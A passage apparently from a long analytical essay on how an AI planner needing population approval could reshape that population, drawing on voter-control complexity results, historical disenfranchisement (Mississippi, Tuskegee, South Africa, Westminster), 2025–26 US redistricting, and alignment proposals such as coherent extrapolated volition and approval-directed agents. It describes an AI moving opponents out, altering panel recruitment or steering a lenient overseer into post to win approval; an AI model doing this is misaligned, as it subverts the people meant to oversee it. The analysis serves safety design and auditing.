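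*Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (Chavrimootoo, Le and Nguyen, 2026) studies the optimisation versions of control, where the goal is to find the smallest change that works. Faliszewski and colleagues had already found polynomial-time approximations for several kinds of weighted election. But Kellerhals and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no efficient approximation exists for adding bundles of voters in plurality elections with many candidates.

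A planner that simply moves people out of a district where few approve, as described earlier, needs none of these calculations.

### When the planner doesn't know every vote

Most of this research assumes that the chair knows how everyone will vote. That assumption strengthens the results showing that the problem is hard, since they hold even for a chair with full information. A real planner would know less, so the results showing that the problem is easy may not apply to it.

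Reger's *Voter Control in k-Approval and k-Veto under Partial Information* examines nine ways in which the chair's knowledge could be incomplete. The chair has to guarantee a win whatever the missing information turns out to be. Under plurality voting, working out which voters to add remains easy in all nine cases. If each voter approves of exactly two candidates, the problem becomes NP-complete in four of the nine cases when the chair is unsure about the voters it could add. Uncertainty about voters who have already registered doesn't have this effect.

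For a single plan, missing information means that more people have to be removed, but working out whom to remove is no harder. A cautious planner can treat everyone it isn't sure of as an opponent. If it can identify only 36 of the town's 45 approvers, it should remove the 40 of the other 64 residents who are easiest to remove, so that the 36 make up 60% of the remaining 60. That takes 15 more departures than full information would, but the planner can still choose them by sorting the 64 by how hard each is to remove.

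The difficulty can also depend on when the chair must decide. In *Online Voter Control in Sequential Elections*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe study a chair who must decide about each voter before seeing later votes, such as a dean who collects paper ballots around a room and can pocket a few. For some voting rules they constructed for the purpose, the problem is PSPACE-complete even with two candidates, which means it is at least as hard as anything in NP and probably harder.

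Under plurality voting, the problem stays easy when voters appear one at a time. A candidate going door to door who can persuade only a few people to register should persuade each unregistered supporter she meets until she reaches her limit. A planner could likewise offer each opponent it meets a grant to leave until enough have accepted. But if opponents' prices differ, the planner can no longer sort them by price first, so it may pay one a high price just before meeting another who would have left for less.

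### The case for complexity as a barrier

The argument for relying on hardness is that people who would have to solve an NP-hard problem to rig an election "might as well avoid cheating altogether", as Meir and colleagues put it. The people running the election lose nothing, because counting the votes can remain easy.

In *Hybrid Elections Broaden Complexity-Theoretic Resistance to Control*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2008) combined several voting rules into one that is resistant to all twenty standard types of control, including adding and deleting voters, but still allows the winner to be found in polynomial time. The combined rule is artificial and unlikely to be adopted in practice. Fallback voting, a natural rule, comes close, as it is resistant to 20 of the 22 types on a slightly longer list.

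Defenders can also answer the experiments with a theorem cited by Faliszewski and colleagues. It says that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can solve an NP-hard problem with only a *sparse* set of errors. A set is sparse if the number of its members up to a given size grows no faster than a polynomial in that size. Every fast method must therefore fail on a great many elections. But the number of possible elections grows exponentially, so those failures could still be a tiny fraction of the total. The theorem doesn't show that a typical election is safe, and Faliszewski and colleagues call NP-hardness only a first step towards security.

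Yang similarly accepts that experiments have weakened the case for complexity as a barrier, but argues that researchers can't fully understand a problem without knowing how hard it is in theory. That is a good reason to study the complexity of voter control, but it doesn't justify relying on that complexity for protection.

Hardness can also get in the way of those protecting an election. To be sure that a planner couldn't get nine linked plans through by bringing in a few newcomers, an auditor would have to rule out every possible group of them, while a planner that wants to cheat needs to find only one group that works. For a single plan with equal votes, the calculation is as easy for the auditor as for the planner. She can add up the 25 lowest prices among the opponents to see how much it would cost to change the result.

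## How have governments changed electorates to get the votes they needed?

Governments have reshaped electorates for centuries without solving hard computational problems. They usually used race, address or type of housing to identify a group that voted against them, then changed voting rules, electoral boundaries or the makeup of a neighbourhood. The better-documented cases show roughly what reshaping costs, how long it lasts and who can stop it.

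### Removing voters without naming them

In 1890 nearly 58% of Mississippi's people were Black, so white Democrats could not count on winning a free statewide election. They had retaken the state in 1875 through organised violence and fraud, and in 1889 their candidate for governor officially received 99.98% of the vote. A constitutional convention in 1890 gave them a more permanent way to win elections.

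The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from denying anyone the vote because of race, so delegates to Mississippi's 1890 constitutional convention wrote rules to exclude Black voters without mentioning race. Voters had to pay a poll tax, meet long residence requirements and, from 1892, read a section of the state constitution or explain it after hearing it. White registrars judged the answers. By 1892, only about 8,600 of roughly 147,000 Black men of voting age were registered.

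Some white voters probably stopped voting too. Officials counted about 85,000 votes for governor in 1889, when the Democrat had no real opponent, and 65,000 in 1895, when a Populist won 28%. This comparison is rough because the 1889 count may well include fraudulent votes.

Louisiana followed in 1898, requiring voters to be literate or own property. It exempted men who could vote on 1 January 1867, along with their sons and grandsons. Black men in Louisiana gained the vote later in 1867, so this "grandfather clause" helped almost only white men. The number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to 5,320 in 1900 and 1,342 in 1904. Neither state put its new constitution to a popular vote, so the people who lost the vote had no say in the change.

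The courts did little to protect Black voters at first. In 1898 the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld Mississippi's rules because, as written, they applied to everyone. It struck down grandfather clauses in 1915, but officials had many other methods. *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) lists several, including primaries open only to white voters, and notes that Black registration in some states was still very low in the mid-1960s. It took a mass movement and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 to change this. In Mississippi, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7% in 1964 to about 60% in 1967.

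### Moving the boundary instead of the people

The Alabama state legislature removed voters from the city of Tuskegee by redrawing its boundary. The number of Black voters in the city had surged after the Second World War. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* attributes this largely to the growth of the Tuskegee Institute, a Black college, and describes a registration drive by a civic association that the sociologist Charles Gomillion helped to build. A brief in *Gomillion v. Lightfoot Briefs; Complaint; Transcript of Record*, from the archive of the Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, puts the city's population at about 5,397 Black and 1,310 white residents. Roughly 400 Black and 600 white residents could vote.

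White voters therefore still had a majority in 1957, but were likely to lose it if registration continued. That year the legislature redrew the city's boundary from a square to a 28-sided figure. The new boundary excluded all but four or five Black voters and no white voters, cutting the Black share of the electorate from 40% to less than 1%. A planner that could redraw the town's limits would likewise not need housing grants.

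Black residents boycotted white-owned shops, and Gomillion and others sued. A district court dismissed the case, ruling that it had no authority over the boundary, and a divided appeals court agreed. In 1960 the Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back, holding that the boundary would violate the Fifteenth Amendment if the residents could prove their allegations. The district court struck down the law in 1961.

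The legislature had made the case easy to prove, because nobody could offer an innocent reason for a boundary that removed only Black voters. A boundary that excluded 250 Black voters and 50 white ones would still have cut the Black share of voters to about 21%, but it might have survived because the state could have pointed to the white residents it had also left out.

### Adding approvers, or threatening to

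South Africa's constitution protected the voting rights of the Cape's Coloured citizens ("Coloured" was the official term for people of mixed descent). Parliament could remove them from the common electoral roll only by a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together. In 1951 the National Party government tried to do it with ordinary majorities, and the country's highest court struck the law down. The government then passed another law making Parliament the final court on such questions, and the judges struck that down too.

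The National Party held 94 of the 159 seats in the lower house, and the Senate had 48 members. A two-thirds majority of the combined 207 members was 138, so the government needed 44 senators, far more than it had. In 1955 it enlarged the Senate to 89 members and changed how provinces chose them, so that the majority party could take all of a province's seats instead of a proportional share. The party won 77 Senate seats, which gave it 171 of the 248 combined votes, five more than it needed.

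Changing how provinces chose senators mattered as much as adding seats, because under a two-thirds rule, replacing an opponent with a supporter closes three times as much of the gap to the required majority as adding a supporter does.

The Senate Act needed only an ordinary majority in each house, while the constitution set a higher threshold for removing Coloured voters. The government could therefore change who sat in the Senate to get the votes it needed to remove them. It also enlarged the highest court to eleven judges for constitutional cases, and in 1957 that court upheld the change with one dissent. The government cut the Senate back to 54 members in 1960, when it no longer needed the extra ones. Coloured voters were left with a separate roll and a few white representatives, whose seats Parliament abolished in 1970.

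British governments have got similar results by threatening to add members. Most bills needed a majority in the House of Lords, but the monarch could create as many new peers as he liked. In 1832 the Lords resisted a bill to extend the vote, and Earl Grey, the prime minister, asked William IV to create enough peers to pass it. The king refused and Grey resigned. Grey's opponents could not form a government amid widespread protest, and the king agreed to his request. Many peers who opposed the bill then stayed away from the vote, and it passed by 106 votes to 22.

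In 1911 H. H. Asquith's government wanted to pass a bill ending the Lords' power to veto most legislation. George V had promised to create new peers if the government first won a general election, and the government had a list of about 250 candidates. The Lords passed the bill by 131 to 114, so the king never had to create any. Because of the election condition, this attempt at least required the support of a much larger body of voters.

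A planner could use such a threat too. Suppose opponents learn that 38 supporters will move into town if the vote on the road fails. The opponents will probably lose either way, so some might approve the road in return for a concession. An auditor comparing the electoral roll with the baseline population would find no difference, even though the planner won those votes by threatening to change the roll.

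### Replacing residents in Westminster

The Conservatives won the 1986 election to Westminster City Council in London by only a few seats. According to the House of Lords' *Magill v. Porter* (2001), the council's leader, Shirley Porter, and several colleagues chose eight "key wards" early the next year and set a target of 2,200 more Conservative supporters across them. A major part of their plan was to sell council flats there instead of letting them to new tenants, since buyers were more likely to vote Conservative. Leading councillors and officials monitored progress towards the target. Their documents often used phrases such as "new residents" as euphemisms for potential Conservative voters.

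When a lawyer advised the Conservatives that they couldn't lawfully sell homes only in marginal wards, they extended the sales to the whole city, which made the policy look more like an ordinary housing programme. They won 45 of the council's 60 seats in 1990. The sales may have contributed, but a very low local tax that year probably did too.

Local electors complained to the council's auditor, John Magill. According to *Wilful Misconduct* (2002), he held Porter and her deputy liable for a loss of about £31 million, one court upheld his decision, and the Court of Appeal reversed it. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, restored it in December 2001. Mondaq's *The Westminster District Audit Case* puts the sum the Lords certified at about £20 million and quotes Lord Bingham calling the policy "a deliberate, blatant and dishonest misuse of public power". Porter settled for £12.3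 million in 2004, 14 years after the election that the policy was meant to win.

### The Curley effect

Politicians can also change an electorate by making life worse for their opponents, as James Michael Curley did in Boston. Besides the conditions for success described earlier, the model that Glaeser and Shleifer built to explain this contains a theory of who moves. People come or go until life in the city is as good as life elsewhere. If the leader taxes each member of the rival group by τ and gives the proceeds to his own group, this means

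$$W_{\text{own}}(\rho) + (1-w)\,\rho\,\tau = U_{\text{own}}(N_{\text{own}})$$

$$W_{\text{rival}}(\rho) - \tau = U_{\text{rival}}(N_{\text{rival}})$$

As before, ρ is the number of rivals per supporter and *w* is the share of the money lost in transfer. *W* is each group's wage, *N* is its size, and *U* is how well off its members must be for *N* of them to live in the city.

A higher tax always makes the leader's group a larger share of the city. The tax has less effect on the vote if the rivals' wages rise sharply when some of them leave, because the rest then have a reason to stay.

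The leader's supporters may end up poorer. If the two groups do complementary work, supporters' wages fall when the rivals leave, and fewer people remain to tax. Glaeser and Shleifer prove that supporters can lose even if no money is wasted. Boston's population grew by 19.5% between 1910 and 1950, compared with 39.3% for Massachusetts and 63.9% for the whole country. Detroit's population fell by 32% between 1970 and 1990, and its household poverty rate rose from 18.6% to 29.8%, yet Coleman Young still kept winning elections there. It is hard to know how much of either city's decline its mayor caused.

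A leader who values prosperity as well as votes can pursue both by attracting people who work in the city but can't vote there. Young tripled the tax on commuters and backed a large business complex. A planner could similarly fill a project with workers who live outside the town.

Glaeser and Shleifer's third case, Zimbabwe, is the closest to an approval constraint. In 2000 Robert Mugabe put a draft constitution to a referendum and lost. Armed groups then seized about 1,500 white-owned farms, and thousands of white people left the country. Mugabe described the groups as independent, but Glaeser and Shleifer cite evidence that officials of his party helped direct and pay them. White voters were few, but Mugabe complained that the farmers had mobilised their workers against him. If that was true, driving out one farmer could affect many votes, whereas the earlier formulas count each departure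 as one vote.

Glaeser and Shleifer suggest several checks. Term limits shorten a leader's time horizon. Another check is to let a wider electorate decide, as when voters across Massachusetts, not just those in its cities, decided whether to ban rent control. They also mention giving property owners more weight, but warn that many of these checks have social downsides.

### Redistricting in 2025 and 2026

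A party needs 218 of the 435 seats to control the US House of Representatives. Redrawing districts changes which voters decide each seat without changing the national electorate. States normally redraw them once a decade, after the census. In 2025 President Donald Trump urged Texas to do it early so that Republicans could win five more seats.

Democratic legislators in Texas walked out for over two weeks (Michigan Public, 2025), but this only delayed the new map. A court found that the map probably discriminated against minority voters, but the Supreme Court overturned that ruling by six votes to three in December (McDowell News, *Map Efforts March On*). By then, California's voters had approved a map designed to win five seats for the Democrats. Lieb (2026), in *Republicans won the redistricting battle*, counted eight states with new maps that Republicans hoped would win them up to 16 more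 seats, compared with up to six for Democrats in California and Utah. About two in five Americans lived in a state with new districts.

In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court made such maps much harder to challenge under the Voting Rights Act. Its ruling in *Louisiana v. Callais* allows a claim of racial discrimination only when the evidence strongly suggests that a state discriminated on purpose. The Court also confirmed that states may draw districts for partisan advantage. A challenger must now produce an alternative map, drawn without using race, that meets all of the state's legitimate aims, including its political ones. If most Black voters in a state are Democrats, an alternative that gives them another seat may take one from the Republicans and so fail this test.

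By June, the new maps had added nearly two points to the national swing Democrats needed to win the House. Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) calculated that Democrats now had to beat Kamala Harris's 2024 margins by 4.9 points, up from 3.1.

Democrats won the House easily in November, with at least 257 seats. Cameron (2026), in *Why Republican redistricting flopped*, looked at nine redrawn districts that forecasters had rated a toss-up or better for the Democrats, and found that Republicans lost all nine. The Associated Press' *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* (2026) judged the effort a failure because Republicans lost the House and most of the seats they had targeted. But Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, compared the result with what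 would probably have happened under the 2024 maps, and found that Republicans won several more seats under the new ones. Rakich's comparison is the better test of whether redrawing the districts helped, because it measures the result against the old maps instead of the party's hopes.

The new maps underperformed partly because Republicans based them on how people had voted in 2024. Trump would have won over 54% of that year's vote in all but one of the redrawn districts, but opinion then moved against him. Nationally, about a third of Hispanic voters backed Republican House candidates, according to the Associated Press, while about four in ten had voted for Trump two years earlier. Redrawing also made some Republicans less familiar to their voters. In a Texas district where the party lost a seat it already held, the representative had not previously represented about three in five voting-age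 residents.

A planner that moves out just enough opponents takes the same risk. After 25 departures the town has exactly 60% support, so one supporter changing their mind would block the road. A cautious planner would move out more opponents than the formula requires, which raises the cost.

### Which checks needed many people

Missouri's legislature passed a congressional map in September 2025 to break up a Democratic district in Kansas City. *Missourians Veto New Gerrymander* (Nichanian, 2026) describes how organisers collected hundreds of thousands of signatures to force a referendum. The state's supreme court blocked officials from using the map before the vote, and Republicans vowed revenge on the judges. The Associated Press reported in late September 2026 that the US Supreme Court had refused to intervene (*Supreme Court rejects a Trump-backed Missouri congressional map for the third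 time*). In November, 62% of voters rejected the map, and 63% voted to keep the one judge on the ballot.

This was the quickest remedy among these cases, and the only one that came before anybody had used the changed electorate in an election:

| Case | Whose help the change needed | What brought a remedy | Time to the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | Convention delegates, then local registrars | A mass movement and federal law | 75 years |
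| Louisiana | Convention delegates, then local registrars | A mass movement and federal law | 67 years |
| Tuskegee | State legislators | A lawsuit by residents | 4 years |
| South Africa | Ordinary majorities in Parliament, then an enlarged court | The end of apartheid | 38 years |
| Westminster | Councillors and housing officials | An auditor and the courts, with a financial penalty only | 14 years |
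| Missouri | State legislators | A petition, a court and a referendum | 14 months |

Courts were most effective when the government couldn't change the judges. South Africa's judges ruled against the government twice, and the government then appointed more judges. Courts can also block changes that voters want. Virginia's voters approved a map that could have given Democrats up to four more seats. The state's supreme court threw it out because legislators had broken the state constitution when they put it on the ballot (PBS, *A state-by-state guide to the redistricting fight*).

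A government that needs many people's help is constrained only if some of them are unwilling to give it. Mississippi's rules depended on registrars in every county, but most of them shared the convention's aims. In 2025 and 2026, however, many politicians refused to help their own party. Lieb reports that Republicans in Kansas and Democrats in Illinois rejected pressure to redraw their maps, and that new maps passed the lower houses of Indiana, South Carolina and Maryland but not the senates.

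Lieb describes party leaders pushing for new maps in fourteen states, not counting Ohio, which was legally required to redraw its map, or Utah and New York, where the changes came from the courts. Seven of the fourteen never used a new map. In five of those seven, legislators from the party that stood to gain refused to go along.

### How far the comparison with an AI planner holds

An AI planner might not need any of these people. If it handles housing applications itself, no housing official has to agree to favour buyers in marginal wards, and no official will keep the memo that later convinces a judge. Developers who want to keep this check would have to require human agreement for steps that affect who can vote, and choose people who are free to refuse.

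The cost of changing an electorate varied enormously. If the whole £31 million loss in Westminster had bought all 2,200 of the supporters Porter wanted, each would have cost about £14,000. Brazilian politicians paid outsiders up to about $24 to transfer their registration. Westminster's cost was higher largely because its new voters needed homes, not just paperwork. Alabama's legislature removed nearly 400 voters from Tuskegee with one law. An AI planner that had to move people would face costs closer to Westminster's, however clever it was, but one that could change a boundary or an eligibility rule would spend almost nothing.

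An AI system would plan such changes much faster than people have, though residents would still take time to move. Curley's first and last campaigns for mayor were about four decades apart, and South Africa's government spent five years getting its law through. An AI planner could prepare hundreds of small changes at once, while courts and auditors might still take years to examine one. Remedies that came after the vote would be even less useful than they were in Westminster, particularly if the plan were hard to undo, such as building a dam.

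The analogy is weaker on motive. In Mississippi and South Africa, taking the vote from Black and Coloured citizens was itself a central aim, and the people responsible often said so. A planner could move opponents out of town without any hostility toward them. An investigator might find no speeches or euphemisms, so a legal test that requires proof of intent could easily miss what the planner had done.

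The test in *Callais* would be especially unsuitable. It would require an auditor to find another plan that served all of the planner's aims equally well without moving anyone. She would fail whenever moving people had made the plan better, and those are the only cases in which a planner has a reason to move them.

Historians can't replay Detroit's past with the original voters to find out whether Young would have chosen the same policies. But developers who have kept a copy of an AI planner can run this kind of experiment by rerunning the planner with the baseline population's votes, as in the test described earlier.

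These examples are a biased sample, because historians and courts tend to remember attempts that were successful, blatant or both. Glaeser and Shleifer chose three leaders who fit their theory, then looked for reasons why New York and Chicago didn't. Without an auditor who could demand its papers, Westminster council might be remembered for an ordinary programme of home sales. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often governments try to change who votes, or how often they succeed. The 2025 and 2026 redistricting is a fairer sample because reporters followed the failures as well, but it can't show how common covert attempts are, since a state can't redraw its map in secret. The cases most likely to be missing are those in which a government changed an electorate gradually, through policies with other plausible purposes. A capable planner trying to avoid objections would probably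 choose that kind of method too.

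## Which alignment proposals rest on the endorsement of a population?

An AI system has a reason to do what these governments did only if someone's endorsement affects its goals or what it is allowed to do. Proposals for aligning advanced AI, or getting it to act as people want, differ in whose endorsement counts. Some rely on all of humanity, some on a thousand survey respondents, and one on a single supervisor.

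How exposed a proposal is to reshaping also depends on who chose those people, when their views are measured, and whether the system can affect who belongs to the group. Timing often matters most, because someone leaving the group can change a later count but not a list that developers have already recorded.

### Killing people who disagree

In Baum's starkest example, an actor who wants an AI to follow one ethical view kills everyone who holds a different one. The AI is designed to act on the combined values of everyone currently alive, so it follows the killer's view, the only one left. This happens without any hacking or malfunction. Such a design may give people an incentive to kill.

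Under a rule that counts living adults, stopping some of them from voting leaves eligible people uncounted, but killing them does not, because the dead aren't eligible. The rule therefore gives no grounds for objecting to the killing. As Baum points out, the objection has to come from a law that society has already adopted or from an ethical theory that doesn't depend on a vote.

In his second example, one country spends its resources on AI research and another on weapons. The first country builds an advanced AI designed to follow the values of all living humans. The second country then kills everyone in the first, and the AI follows the attackers' values. The first country's decision to include everyone made the attack worthwhile. If the AI had served only that country's own citizens, killing them might have stopped it but wouldn't have made it serve the attackers.

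The attackers might not have to kill everyone else. Suppose they make up 40 of every 100 people and the AI needs 60% agreement. Killing 34 of the other 60 would be enough, because 40 is just over 60% of the remaining 66.

Baum doesn't think such attacks are likely in ordinary circumstances. Murder is illegal almost everywhere, and usually only states can kill on the scale required. But a state might take extreme measures to influence an extremely powerful AI, and it might misjudge the consequences. Governments considered nuclear war for decades before scientists discovered nuclear winter, which would threaten the attacker too.

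Both examples affect any design that counts only the people still alive after the killing, but not one that recorded the victims' views beforehand and still counts them. However, a list drawn up today of whose views count would still reflect earlier violence. Indigenous peoples would probably be a much larger share of humanity if colonisers had not killed so many of them, and Baum notes that they tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations. Freezing the list would protect people alive now, but it would also preserve that bias.

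### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided to take box A, but his *volition*, in this sense, is to have box B. The AI would extrapolate everyone's volition and act where the results agree.

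A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so measuring agreement here takes more than counting votes. Preventing something would also take less agreement than making something specific happen. Yudkowsky treats these rules as provisional, because the AI's first task would be to work out what procedure people would want instead of the one its programmers wrote.

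The programmers would choose everyone alive as the first population and let the majority's extrapolated volition decide whether to add others, such as chimpanzees, in the next round. The first population therefore chooses the second, and it could remove members as well as add them. Yudkowsky considers a case where 80% of people remain selfish after extrapolation. He calls it "a real possibility" that this majority would rewrite the procedure to exclude the other 20%.

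In that case the AI would reshape the approving population because its members wanted it to, not to rescue a plan that had failed. Yudkowsky declines to forbid this in advance because he thinks programmers who decided the outcome would be taking over the world. He would allow at most a "Last Judge", who looks at the predicted result and can only let the AI go ahead or stop it.

### Why the living?

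Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, defends starting with living humans because they are a *Schelling point*, an obvious choice that people can settle on without much bargaining. Living people can also withdraw political support if the developers leave them out, which the dead can't do. Young children and uncontacted tribes would count despite having no power over the project, partly because they will have to live in the future that the AI creates.

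A commenter on the page doubts that this choice is obvious. Rich people might want weight to depend on current influence, traditionalists might want to count everyone who has ever lived, and parents of large families might want to count future generations. The commenter also questions whether equal weights would prevent conflict, because researchers, investors and regulators would have much less influence than they have now and so would give up the most by cooperating.

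The commenter's second point is serious, because the main practical argument for including everyone is that it gives nobody a reason to fight over the AI. Baum's two-country example suggests that including everyone may only change what people fight about, since a country that can't control the AI's code might still control who is alive when the AI starts counting people.

Supporters of extrapolation can reply that the AI needs only a model of each person's mind, so it could consider people as they were before an attack. That would be a good defence if the AI had modelled the victims in time and the rules required it to keep counting them. But Arbital starts with "the people who are still alive" and would include the dead only if a supermajority of extrapolated volitions wanted to. After the attack in Baum's example, everyone in that supermajority would be an attacker.

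The victims would be protected only if the attackers, once they knew more and were closer to their better selves, wanted the people they had killed to count. Yudkowsky hopes that extrapolation would bring out this kind of decency but admits he isn't sure. A dated list would protect the victims whatever the attackers were like.

Even a list of people fixed at a certain date might not last. Yudkowsky expects the AI to give way gradually to direct voting as people become wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Those voters would have grown up in a world the AI had helped to shape, and some would not have been on the original list.

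### A second electorate and a second try

Arbital adds a safeguard in case most people turn out to be selfish. The AI first works out what everyone's extrapolated volition would choose. It then asks whether that result is acceptable to a smaller electorate of contributors to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. These contributors are also extrapolated, and can only say yes or no.

If they say no, the AI starts again with all living humans but discards any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes if that part had unchecked power. The contributors then vote on the new result, and if they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

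This procedure opens two more routes to reshaping. Someone could join the second electorate by funding the project, although a funder could only block a result, not choose one. The fallback also changes whose wishes count after the first answer proves unacceptable, much like a planner that requests a new sample of residents when the first one rejects its road. Unlike that planner, the developers would fix the fallback in advance and exclude people's dispositions for a stated reason, so they couldn't keep trying until they liked the answer.

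In 2004, Yudkowsky called it gerrymandering to try workable procedures until one suits the programmer, but he would allow about three tries. Choosing among *k* options gives the chooser log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits of influence over the result, so three tries give about 1.6 bits and sixteen would give 4. This is a useful measure of a designer's discretion, but it treats all options alike, and 1.6 bits could decide the whole result if one of the three populations excluded every opponent.

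### How much say does each person have over their own fate?

People's extrapolated volitions may still conflict, and Arbital suggests settling such conflicts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of a kind of parliament in which delegates bargain. A group that cares intensely about one issue can use most of its influence on it, so a few vegans could protect animals if nobody else cared much.

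Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in this arrangement. In Bostrom's original version, delegates bargain as though, if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen member will become dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and that the hell they would create is 100 times as bad for the others as heaven would be good. If heaven is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, the random draw is worth

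$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

to everyone else. That is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the other 99% would let the cruel 1% have all the world's resources in exchange for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agreed in a 2023 note on Arbital that this is reason enough not to start from a random dictator.

The flaw also makes reshaping the population much more effective. Adding one person to a town of 100 hardly matters under a 60% rule. In this parliament, one sufficiently cruel person could decide the whole future, so adding or removing that person could change the outcome completely.

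Forum critics point out that the obvious repair, removing the random draw, would leave a united majority of 51% with no reason to bargain, so it could do whatever it liked to the other 49%. Others have replied that limiting how bad any outcome can count would remove the original problem. If hell counted as only 10 times as bad as heaven is good, the draw would be worth 0.89 to the majority, and the cruel 1% could demand far less. But somebody would have to choose that limit, and a minority facing real torture might reasonably object to a low one.

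The critics trace both problems to the same cause. An AI that follows the wishes of a whole group will adopt some wishes about what should happen to each person in it, and one person among billions has almost no influence over which wishes those are. The critics propose counting a wish about someone only if it expresses concern for her well-being or if she would approve of the AI counting it.

This rule would make some kinds of reshaping harder. A majority's wish to take away Carla's vote or have her leave town is a wish about Carla, so it wouldn't count unless she agreed, even if her neighbours said that moving would be good for her. The rule gives less protection against adding supporters, because a wish to invite newcomers isn't about Carla even if it leaves her outvoted. It also needs a clear line between wishes about a person and wishes that merely affect her. If the road would run past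 Carla's house, giving her a say over every wish that affected her would let her veto the road.

### Serving many people, or one

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes AI that starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. As Baum describes the design, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. Everyone's preferences are therefore part of its target, and no plan has to pass a vote. Russell also briefly discusses "preference engineering", which Baum highlights because most writing on the subject treats society's values as fixed.

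Whether such a machine would gain from changing who counts depends on how it combines people's preferences. Suppose a plan is worth 9, 6 and 3 to three residents. Removing the third resident would lower the total from 18 to 15 but raise the average from 6 to 7.5. A machine that maximized the average would therefore do better if the least satisfied resident left, even though the plan benefits her. If the plan were worth −3 to her, her leaving would raise both the total and the average.

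This is a danger only if the machine leaves out people who have gone. A machine that counts everyone present when it made the decision would also count the third resident's wish to stay. Designers who adopt Russell's approach would have to specify whose preferences count, because "human preferences" could mean those of people alive now or of people alive when the plan is complete.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a design with a single approver. His *approval-directed agent* takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. The agent has no separate goal for which it needs the overseer's approval. Its developers choose the overseer, and the agent estimates how the overseer would judge each action before taking it.

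A population of one seems extremely easy to reshape, since replacing one person changes all of it. Outsiders who want control of the agent would have a strong reason to replace the overseer. But the agent itself gains nothing by doing so if each action has to appeal to the current overseer, who would have to favour his own replacement. This assumes that "the overseer" means a named person who judges the action beforehand. If it means whoever holds the post when somebody rates the action, an agent that plans ahead might benefit from getting a more lenient person into the job.

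Christiano's design avoids most of the incentive to reshape a population because it relies on the approval of a single overseer. The agent might still mislead that overseer, and one person may approve things that most people would hate.

### Surveys that advise and votes that bind

Two AI companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on *Collective Constitutional AI*. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people, compared their judgments with its written rules for its models, and decided which changes to make. It published the survey in August 2025.

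The companies ran both surveys before changing anything in response, so no model could affect who took part. The respondents also had no power to block a model. Defenders of such surveys can fairly say that reshaping the group isn't a concern when respondents only advise and developers decide. But this also makes the surveys a weak form of public control, because a developer can ignore an answer it doesn't like without changing who gave it.

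If a survey became binding, its small size would be a problem because replacing relatively few respondents could change the result. Suppose a company promised to release only models approved by 60% of a 1,000-person panel, and 450 members approved of the latest one. Replacing 150 opponents with supporters would meet the threshold. Whoever recruited the panel, including an AI managing the recruitment, could do this without relocating anyone, by sending out different invitations.

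Companies also train models on the judgments of a less visible population, the people they pay to rate answers. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, say that in practice, alignment to aggregate preference means alignment to "whichever preferences annotation budgets happened to sample". A company could unintentionally shift its model's values by changing that sample for ordinary reasons, such as the cost of raters in different countries.

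### Approval at every stage of development

Bachmann and colleagues published a framework in May 2026 that would let everyone affected by an AI system help decide whether to build it, what data to collect, how to label the data, what kind of model to use and what the training should reward. They accept that some groups' views may deserve more weight at some stages than at others.

Spreading decisions over several stages would make it harder to control the whole process by capturing a single vote. But each stage could have a different electorate, so someone who lost a vote on a model's purpose might still get much of what they wanted from a friendlier electorate voting on its training data. The early votes happen before the system exists, but once deployed, it could influence later votes about its own behaviour or its successor.

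Bachmann and colleagues also suggest that civil society groups, regulators or other organisations with technical expertise could represent the public. That may be the only practical way to hold an informed vote on model architecture, but it also makes the voting population easier to reshape. If 40% of a million people approve and the rule requires 60%, a planner has to replace 200,000 opponents. If ten organisations vote instead and four approve, it has to replace only two.

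They aim to show where collective decisions arise and how to evaluate ways of making them, so they don't prescribe a particular voting procedure. How exposed their approach is to reshaping of the population therefore depends on choices that a developer or legislature has yet to make.

### Only systems that people have approved

A stricter proposal is that an AI system should affect only people who have approved it. This resembles the rule in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* that everyone an action might harm should agree to it first. Approval is required from everyone the system affects, so the system can change whose approval it needs by changing its plans.

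Much of this is the proposal's intended result. If Carla refuses and the system then leaves her alone, it has respected her decision. The system also can't drive her out of town to remove her objection, because that would affect her and so require her approval. A rule that counts the approval of current residents lacks this protection.

The rule's weak point is the meaning of "affect". A planner could harm Carla indirectly, for instance by raising rents across the town, and argue that the market, not the planner, had affected her. If the rule counted every indirect effect, a very powerful AI would probably need the consent of nearly everyone on Earth and could do almost nothing.

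The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets a looser condition for lifting its proposed ban, "strong public buy-in." People would give that support before anyone built a superintelligence, so the system couldn't change who gave it. But companies and governments could use existing AI to win the public over. The condition also doesn't provide for another vote if the public changes its mind after the ban ends.

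### The case against asking a population

Kazeev and Phan reject the idea that combined preferences should determine an AI's values. They would train AI to be competent and require it to be factually accurate, honest and lawful, and no majority could remove those requirements. People's preferences would still settle matters such as language and local custom, as well as genuine trade-offs such as economic growth against conservation.

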